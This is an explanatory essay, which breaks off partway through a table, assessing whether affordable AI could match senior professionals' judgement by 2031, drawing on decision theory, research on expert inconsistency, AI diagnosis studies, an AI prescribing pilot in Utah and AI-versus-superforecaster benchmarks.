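# Whether AI can match the judgement of senior professionals, cheaply and at scale, within about five years

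## What is being claimed, and how it could be tested

Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect that by about the end of 2031, five years from now, cheap and widely available AI systems will reason and judge as well as senior professionals. A senior professional here means someone with roughly ten or more years in a field whom others trust to decide without a superior checking each step. The same people expect the systems to be good enough to make the decisions in running a company that depend more on judgement than on procedure, such as whom to hire, what to charge or which project to stop. Ordinary use today is far from this. In 2025, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), but the largest gains came before the decision, in gathering information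 and finding options.

The expectation combines five claims that can fail separately. They concern quality (the standard is a senior professional, not an average one), the kind of work (decisions that need judgement), cost, availability, and the date. An AI system might give legal advice as well as a law firm partner but cost more. It might be cheap and excellent at reading scans, where there is a right answer, but poor at deciding whether to close a clinic. A company or a government might keep the best systems for itself. The first four claims might also all come true, but not until 2040.

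An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, and produces text, code or images in reply to a request. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or email. A scaffold, which some companies call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and instructions.

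### A company with no employees

*Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025), by consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes what might follow if all five claims held. In its imagined scenario, an insurance executive wakes to the news that a competitor has opened with no employees. The competitor advertises premiums 50% lower, round-the-clock service and settlements in minutes. Within hours, the executive's company has lost much of its stock market value. Inside the new firm, specialised agents do the work of each department, a lead agent in each department assigns tasks and resources, and an AI chief executive sets the strategy.

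The article is more a warning to clients than a forecast. Lukic and colleagues say that no true AI-only firm exists, and they do not know whether one will arrive in "five years or 15", a range about as wide as the broader dispute over the date. They list obstacles: reasoning through long chains of smaller decisions, coordinating many agents, keeping a company's records in usable form, and dealing with customers, regulators and suppliers. The law is another obstacle, since no jurisdiction recognises an AI as a legal person. An AI therefore cannot lead a company, sign a binding document or owe the owners a duty of loyalty, so Lukic and colleagues expect human founders to carry those responsibilities for the foreseeable future.

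Most of the advantages in the insurance story come from speed and low wages, but they would be worth little without judgement about which risks to accept, which claims to doubt and how much to concede to keep a customer. An insurer that charged half the usual premium and priced its risks badly would lose money faster than its rivals.

The San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI is already trying something similar on a small scale. In November 2026 it launched Steve-001, a harness in which a network of agents runs three small online businesses that Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports mixed early results: one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another is still slightly below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to assess. She also describes a routine website update that stalled. A growth agent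 assigned the job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. The models very probably knew how to update a website, but the scaffold lacked a rule about who does what. The system later gained a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. In practice, any trial of an AI in a company tests a model and its scaffold together.

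Skyfall AI markets Steve as "the world's first AI CEO", but according to the same announcement, a human owner sets the direction of the business and makes its critical decisions. The expectation about 2031 concerns those decisions.

### What judgement means

Judgement, in the sense that matters here, is deciding what to do when the facts are incomplete, the aims conflict and no rule gives the answer. Three economists have isolated the part of it that is not prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard theory of choice. A decision-maker picks an action *x* from a set *X*. The payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) depends on the action and on the state of the world *θ*, which is uncertain. A prediction is a signal *s* that narrows the uncertainty, replacing the distribution *F*(*θ*) with a better informed one, *F*(*θ*|*s*). The decision-maker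 then solves:

max over *x* in *X* of ∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*)

Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean the effort of working out *u*, that is, how good or bad each action would be in each state. Textbooks usually take *u* as given.

Their main example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be obvious. When it is unsure, it needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. Suppose the first mistake costs $20 in lost goodwill and the second $180. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If the lost goodwill is really worth $60, the threshold rises to 25%. The fraud detector is the same in both cases, and making it more accurate would not help the bank decide which figure to use. The same problem arises in radiology.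 A program may give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but somebody must still decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

This theory assumes that only humans exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues justified the assumption by arguing that AI at the time had no way to work out what people value. Current models have been trained on an enormous number of recorded decisions, often with the reasons people gave for them, and may infer many payoffs from those. They would probably do worst where similar decisions are rare or where nobody wrote the reasons down.

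*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes the concept of judgement more useful for testing by dividing it into two kinds. Payoff judgement is knowing the right action in a given state, and opportunity judgement is noticing that something can be improved. In the paper's model, a worker finds a further improvement with probability *γ* in each round, each improvement is worth *M*, and work stops the first time the worker finds none. The expected total value is *γM*/(1 − *γ*), which is *M* when *γ* = 0.5 and 9*M* when *γ* = 0.9. A tool that raises *M* therefore helps a worker with *γ* = 0.9 nine times as much as one with *γ* = 0.5.

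Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that better tools make opportunity judgement more valuable, and that full automation, which requires someone to specify the judgement in advance, may become less likely as tools improve. This is a serious argument against the five-year expectation, but it holds only as long as people are the ones who notice opportunities, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. Benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, are little help in testing whether AI can notice opportunities, because whoever writes the tasks has already done so.

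### How good the human standard is

Matching a senior professional's judgement is most valuable where that judgement is good. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

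Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to test intuitions about which of them would develop typhoid. The intuitions seemed to be confirmed because the physician did not wash between patients and so infected them.

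A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, cited by Kahneman and Klein, found real expertise among accountants and insurance analysts but poor performance among stockbrokers and people who select personnel. Auditors appeared in both groups. They may do well with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much less well with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider such "fractionated" expertise normal, so "as good as a senior auditor" is a different standard for different parts of an auditor's work.

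In irregular environments, even crude methods can outperform experienced people. Kahneman and Klein report a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency. But these rules need a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and stable conditions. A decision to enter a new market or replace a chief engineer has none of these.

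Senior people also disagree with one another far more than their employers expect. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an experiment at an insurance company. Underwriters priced identical policies, and the median difference between two underwriters' prices, divided by the average of the two, was 55%. For claims adjusters valuing identical claims, it was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect among experts, and the median answer was 10%. In an example from Jason Collins, prices of $200 and $400 differ by about two thirds on this measure. At 55%, one underwriter asks $10,000 where another asks about $17,600, so at least one of them is wrong, whatever the correct price is.

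Executives also underestimate how uncertain they should be. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns, collected from finance executives over ten years. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, found that chief financial officers widen their ranges after a miss, but by much too little. According to the magazine Benefits Canada, the average adjustment was about 7.5 percentage points when they needed a further 23.1, and even those with the longest records never widened their ranges enough.

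Disagreement among experts makes the quality claim harder to test in nearly all fields, though easier to meet in some. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated the same AI replies. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between replies, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, apparently because they had different views of good care. Averaging their ratings into a single score hides this disagreement, and adding more raters would not resolve it.

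When AI does the marking, it may apply a different standard from human experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared judgements of scientific peer reviews on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect. On whether a criticism was significant, pairs of human experts agreed at only 0.44. An AI and a human agreed at 0.43 to 0.55, so by that measure the AI had already reached the human level. But pairs of AI models agreed at 0.83 to 0.88, which suggests that they share a standard somewhat different from the human one. There is no direct evidence about which standard is closer to the truth. The same doubt applies to a study by Serafin Grundl, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). AI systems and economists estimated the same effects from data and reached similar median answers, with more extreme answers among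 the humans. AI reviewers then ranked all three AI systems above the humans. The similar medians are solid evidence of competence, but the ranking is weaker evidence, at least until human experts confirm it.

### A late but cheap supplier

A manufacturer deciding whether to switch suppliers is a small example of a decision that takes judgement. Its current supplier often delivers a part late, and the next-best supplier would deliver on time but charge $120,000 a year more.

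Someone first has to gather the facts. Last year 10 of 40 deliveries came late, each late delivery stopped the production line and cost about $4,000, and the contract runs out in June. An AI agent with access to the files can collect all this. It will miss anything that isn't in them, such as the largest customer saying over lunch that it would leave after one more delay.

The next step is to predict the number of late deliveries next year. There will be 10 again if next year resembles last year, but there may be 5 if the supplier's new warehouse works as promised.

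Weighing the aims is the step that Agrawal and colleagues would call judgement. With 10 late deliveries, the cheap supplier is worth keeping if each one costs the firm less than $12,000 in total. With 5, the limit is $24,000. The stopped line accounts for $4,000 of that, so the firm has to decide whether the damage to customers' trust costs more than the remaining $8,000 or $20,000 per delivery. The finance director and the head of sales will give different answers, and each will be right about part of the firm's interest. Some aims may also be hard to price, such as loyalty to a supplier who extended credit in a bad year.

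Deciding means committing to one course at a particular moment, based on what is known by then. It also includes seeing that "switch or stay" may be the wrong question, since the firm could split its orders, hold more stock, or offer a new contract with penalties for delay. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, who wrote the World Economic Forum article, worries about this. A manager can carefully examine three options from an AI without ever asking whether they were the right three, and so still approve the decision but no longer shape it.

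Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. That person signs the contract, explains a stoppage to the customer, and may lose their job over it. Under present law an AI could not take on this role, even if it were better than any manager at the earlier steps. The expectation about 2031 does not strictly require AI to be accountable, but firms may refuse to hand over decisions until they know who would be accountable for them.

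The feedback is also poor, because a firm that drops the supplier never learns how the supplier would have performed. One good year with the replacement proves little, so neither the manager nor an AI trained on the outcome would learn much from it.

### Evidence for and against each part

A program can mark tasks that have exact answers. For open-ended work, graders often use a rubric, a list of separate requirements. A rubric for a memo on the supplier might require it to give the end date of the contract, compare quotes and calculate the $12,000 limit. A memo could meet every requirement and still recommend the wrong course. Graders can instead compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This catches more mistakes, but experts disagree about which work is better. The most direct method is to let the AI decide and see how the business is affected, but that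 takes months, and luck plays a large part in any single case.

| Part of the claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | In blind comparisons on real work, experts rate the AI's decisions at least as highly as those of people with ten or more years in the field, and later results agree | AI matches junior or average staff but a gap to senior people persists in one generation of models after another, or AI makes rare disastrous errors that senior people avoid |
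| Kind of work | AI systems that decide on prices, hiring or suppliers for many months do as well as experienced managers in comparable firms | Success stays limited to tasks with a checkable answer or a question that a human has framed, and results worsen when people stop correcting the decisions |
| Cost | The full cost of an acceptable decision, including checking and repairing mistakes, is far below the professional's | Checking a decision takes a senior person about as long as making it |
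| Availability | An ordinary small company can buy or download the system and use it without specialist staff | The systems that meet the quality standard remain with a few laboratories, governments or large clients |
| Date | The other four hold together, in several fields, by the end of 2031 | At least one of the four still fails at that date |

Because experts disagree with each other, a fairer test of quality than agreement with one particular expert is whether the AI's decisions differ from an expert's by no more than another expert's would. Requiring agreement with one expert is too strict, since a second expert would often fail that test. The test should also compare how the AI's decisions and the experts' decisions turn out. That comparison has to count rare, serious errors as well as average results, because an underwriter who prices 99 policies slightly better than a colleague but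 ruins the company on the hundredth is the worse underwriter.

Cost comparisons usually use hourly rates. Lukic and colleagues put the coding agent Devin at $9 an hour in 2025, against $30 to $75 for a human programmer. Prices have fallen since, but a low hourly rate is little evidence that judgement-heavy work will be cheap if a senior person must check every decision. The cost claim therefore depends on the quality claim, because a less reliable system takes up more of the professional's time.

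The forecast could also be wrong only about the date. Lukic and colleagues allow fifteen years, until 2040, for an AI-only firm. A system that passed the other four tests in 2034 would arrive too late for the five-year forecast but would confirm nearly everything else in it.

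## Medical diagnosis: Microsoft's system against physicians

Diagnosis is one of the easier places to test the expectation, because a solved case has a known answer to mark against. It also takes some judgement, since a doctor has to decide which questions to ask, which tests are worth their price and when to stop looking. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a scaffold that leads a general language model through these decisions. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the system far outscored physicians on the same simulated patients.

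### How the system works through a case

Medical AI models typically receive all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that first described the system, used 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. One opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on a scan and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The system can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a diagnosis, but it can diagnose only once.

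A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between those diseases. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper tests when they would be as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel debates and then agrees on its next step, committing to a diagnosis only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.

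A test helps distinguish between two diseases if its result is more likely with one than the other. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having disease A and a 40% chance of having disease B. If a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B, a positive result raises the probability of A to 93%. If it comes back positive in 70% of patients with either disease, the result leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the test isn't worth paying for.

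The answers come from another language model, the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It gives only what a doctor could learn from the specific question or test, refuses vague requests such as "blood work", and does not interpret results. Early in development, it replied "Not Available" when a test was missing from the file, but this revealed that the test was unlikely to help find the diagnosis. It now invents a plausible result without saying so. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, questioned eight, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. The invented results may still be more helpful than real ones, since the Gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it invents them and real tests sometimes mislead.

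Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. An automated grader then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 counts as correct and means that the core disease is right and the patient's care would be largely the same. Nori and colleagues had physicians mark 112 diagnoses independently. The physicians disagreed with the grader on five, and found it too strict on four of those. Lenient marking therefore probably does not explain the system's high scores.

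DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language column on the *Science* paper, describes a case in which the panel helped. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's model GPT-5, working alone, ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

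### The results of October 2026

The *Science* study used the 304 NEJM cases and added 325 cases from emergency patients that were more typical. The physicians, mostly from general practice and general internal medicine, worked alone. On the NEJM cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

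DoNews also gives the estimated cost of visits and tests for the NEJM cases:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a cost budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. The scaffold added 4.3 percentage points, and its larger effect was to cut spending by about a third. Without a budget, MAI-DxO still spent more per case than the physicians, but it spent about $6,500 per correct diagnosis, compared with roughly $13,000 for the physicians. With a budget, it spent about $2,800 per correct diagnosis. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case in 2025.

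Changing the model between the two versions of the study made surprisingly little difference. In the preprint, the same panel without a budget scored 81.9% using OpenAI's earlier model o3. Some of the remaining cases may be nearly impossible to solve from the file, or the grader may reject reasonable answers. Either way, this benchmark has little room to show further progress.

### What critics said about the 2025 version

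The gap was wider in the preprint. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which ran several panels in parallel and combined their answers, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while the physicians diagnosed 20%. The 21 physicians were from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average, they attempted 36 of the 56 cases and spent about 12 minutes on each. Microsoft barred them from using search engines or any other outside source, mainly because the NEJM cases and their solutions are online.

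In *AI vs doctors*, a BMJ blog post, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians had to work without the books and colleagues they normally rely on. They also thought that 21 generalists were too few and that the cases were too unusual to represent ordinary practice, and they noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. Mind Matters (2025) reported a further objection from a Dr Ng that the cases were already solved and published, so the model might have been repeating answers from its training data.

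The later study addressed several of these points. It has been through peer review at *Science*. Allowing references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so banning them did make the original comparison unfair, but a gap of 47 points remained. The emergency cases partly addressed the complaint about unusual diseases. The physicians did much better on these than on the NEJM cases, but the gap was still large, at 33 points.

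Memorisation was already an unlikely explanation in 2025. Nori and colleagues withheld the 56 most recent cases from the developers until the system was finished. NEJM published most of those after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. With only 21 physicians, the preprint is limited evidence about doctors in general, but the best of them scored only 41%, so a few weak participants did not produce the result.

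The choice of physicians for comparison is a more serious problem, and the later study did not change it. As Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the doctors were not specialists working together on difficult cases. Twelve years in practice would make a physician senior by the standard used here, but a general practitioner with a baffling cancer case sends the patient to an oncologist. Hospitals trust specialists to decide such cases, often several at once. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, and argue that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases. This fairly describes the system's advantage, but it is also a reason not to read 83% against 36% as a victory over senior professionals in their own fields.

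### How much of this is judgement

MAI-DxO makes some decisions that a multiple-choice examination leaves out. It has to identify what is missing from a short description and decide whether another test is worthwhile. In one case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model o3, used alone, suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The answer was yes, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

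That was a good question, but the simulation made it easier to ask. The Gatekeeper gives accurate answers from the case file, in clinical language, while a real patient might well deny drinking hand sanitizer. Patients also forget symptoms, minimise them or mention the important one only as they are leaving. A doctor has to gain their trust and decide how much of their account to believe. The Gatekeeper also supplies examination findings in words, so the system doesn't have to notice them itself.

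The scoring also leaves out much of the weighing of outcomes that Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. Every wrong diagnosis counts the same, whether it delays treatment for a rash or a cancer. The version without a budget costs $3,189 more per case than the version with one and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate, which works out to roughly $140,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying if the missed disease is fatal and treatable, but not if nothing can be done about it. Tests can also be painful or risky, or take longer than the patient can wait. The people who configure the system decide how much it may spend, and the benchmark does not test whether the system could make that decision well.

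The NEJM set also contains no healthy patients, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A system biased towards diagnosing rare diseases could score well on these cases and still recommend biopsies for many healthy people. *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, in the trade publication The Stack, raises the concern that the system might find rare diseases but miss common ones. The emergency cases offer some reassurance about common diseases, though emergency patients are much more likely to be seriously ill than people who visit a general practitioner.

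Nobody in the study had to choose a treatment, persuade a reluctant patient to accept it, or see the patient again a month later. Treatment decisions are harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares the decisions of an agent called MIRA with hospital records of each patient's procedures and medications, as well as the diagnosis. This covers more of a doctor's work, but it treats the hospital's decisions as correct, so an agent that chose a better drug than the original doctors would lose marks.

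Solved cases with clear cues also come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, and they suit training with checkable rewards, in which software automatically tests whether a model's answer is right. Company decisions that depend heavily on judgement rarely have either advantage, so success on these cases is weaker evidence about how well AI would make them.

### Studies with real patients

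Another *Science* study, from spring 2026, tested OpenAI's model o1 on cases from a real emergency department. In the early stages, when little information was available, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. That lead of 12 to 17 points is much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but the two studies used different models, doctors and cases, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from working with real records. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, advises using such models for second opinions until studies that follow patients forward in time have confirmed their value.

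Google has gone further and had a diagnostic AI, AMIE, talk with patients. DoNews describes a study of AMIE with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which the hospital announced on October 9, 2026. Patients chatted with AMIE by text from home about their symptoms and history, then saw a doctor, who could read the conversation or a summary beforehand. Ninety-eight patients completed both steps, and a physician supervised every chat as it happened. This feasibility study is evidence that the arrangement can work in a clinic, but it does not settle whether AMIE could work without supervision.

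Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. DoNews reports that one aim is to test whether the system can help decide which emergency patients to see first. In late October 2026, EconoTimes reported that Microsoft had given no start date. Even with good results, the study would not show whether patients recover sooner or suffer less harm when a hospital follows the system's advice. That would take a trial that assigns some patients to care with the system and others to care without it, then follows both groups.

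### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has given an AI real authority over a much smaller decision. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health assesses acne and issues a first prescription without a visit to a doctor. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

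*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, the AI's decisions take effect before a physician reviews them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The second stage removes the patient's wait but saves physicians little time, because they still review every case. The large savings in labour come only in the third stage, when physicians review a sample.

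Reviewing 500 patients is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in all 500, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Sampling after that would be slow to find the remaining errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, a bad one would take 50 weeks on average to turn up, nearly the whole length of the pilot. Utah can accept this because the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, so the worst mistake is unlikely to be very harmful, but the same numbers would be alarming for chemotherapy.

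ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two similar new pilots in Utah, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. In both, officials set in advance which decisions the AI may make.

A company could copy these stages for customer refunds or small purchases, where it makes hundreds of similar decisions and can reverse most of the bad ones. Copying them for factory closures would be much harder, because few firms make a hundred such decisions, and the first factory would be gone before a reviewer could tell whether closing it was right.

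## Predicting events: AI systems against the best human forecasters

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on published cases, so its researchers had to check that the models had not memorised the answers. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because their answers do not exist yet. No model can have learned in training whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and the answer will be known within weeks. Forecasting also requires an important part of judgement, the ability to weigh incomplete facts without a rule for combining them.

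The human standard here is the superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and their team won. Superforecasters don't have to be senior professionals in the subject they are forecasting. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, even experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. The finance executives who were overconfident about stock-market returns are one example. An AI system that matched superforecasters would therefore probably forecast better than most senior professionals.

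### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose two managers make forecasts about their firm's suppliers:

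| Question | Outcome | Cautious manager | Score | Bold manager | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the supplier's new warehouse open by March? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will a rival supplier go bankrupt this year? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will there be five or fewer late deliveries? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.163 | | 0.272 |

The bold manager was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse average, because squaring the errors gives large ones much more weight. The manager would have done better by answering 50% each time.

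The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the Brier score to a scale on which higher is better. Their Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The cautious manager scores 59.6 and the bold one 47.9, though these are not percentages of correct answers.

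*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, scores forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The superforecasters averaged 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on the betting site Polymarket (lower is better). One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would lead whichever way it went. Sixteen races on one night are weak evidence of skill, though. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about several Democrats, and in a good year for Democrats those forecasts tend to be right together.

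### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models 500 new questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent events, and half are "market questions", which come from betting and forecasting sites. The two halves count equally. One dataset question was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average, and one market question was whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of 2025. Some questions have little to do with anything a company would want to know, such as those about chess players' ratings, which *AIA Forecaster* objects to.

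The Forecasting Research Institute collected its human forecasts only once, in July 2024. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), superforecasters and members of the public each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and the institute combined the answers within each group. One reader of the institute's 2025 results commented that it was unfair to compare a single model with a whole group. The group's median is a harder standard than a typical superforecaster, because individual errors partly cancel out.

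Today's leading systems have not answered the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. For an event that happened, a market price of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04, which is 0.03 worse. A market price of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is 0.09 better. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters of known ability did on them.

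When the benchmark began in 2024, the public's median forecast beat every AI model. By October 2025, the public's forecast had fallen to 22nd place. The best model at that time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues estimated May 2027 instead. Two months of the difference came from the change to the Brier Index alone, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

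Parity came sooner than either central estimate, though within both intervals. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour systems that can look up long series of figures.

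"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the observed one would be common even between equally good forecasters. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were 0.14 to 0.16, so a real difference is more plausible, but there are too few data to establish one.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old results from people who worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and in experiments teams have beaten individuals. The criticism is fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it. The institute agrees that its statistical link to the 2024 results becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for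 autumn 2026. In November, after talking to people at the institute, the blogger Scott Alexander still judged that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. His *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that address much of Good Judgment's criticism. Its human team is ten "Pros", chosen for their records on the site, who forecast current questions and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question, and the AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, had an hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in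 April.

Metaculus first ranks the bots on questions that the Pros do not answer, then combines the forecasts of the best ten into a team. If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability of yes given by the bot team and *h* is the probability given by the Pros. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. To illustrate each average score, the last column of the table shows the probability that the bot team would have given to the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 60%.

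| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 54.9% |
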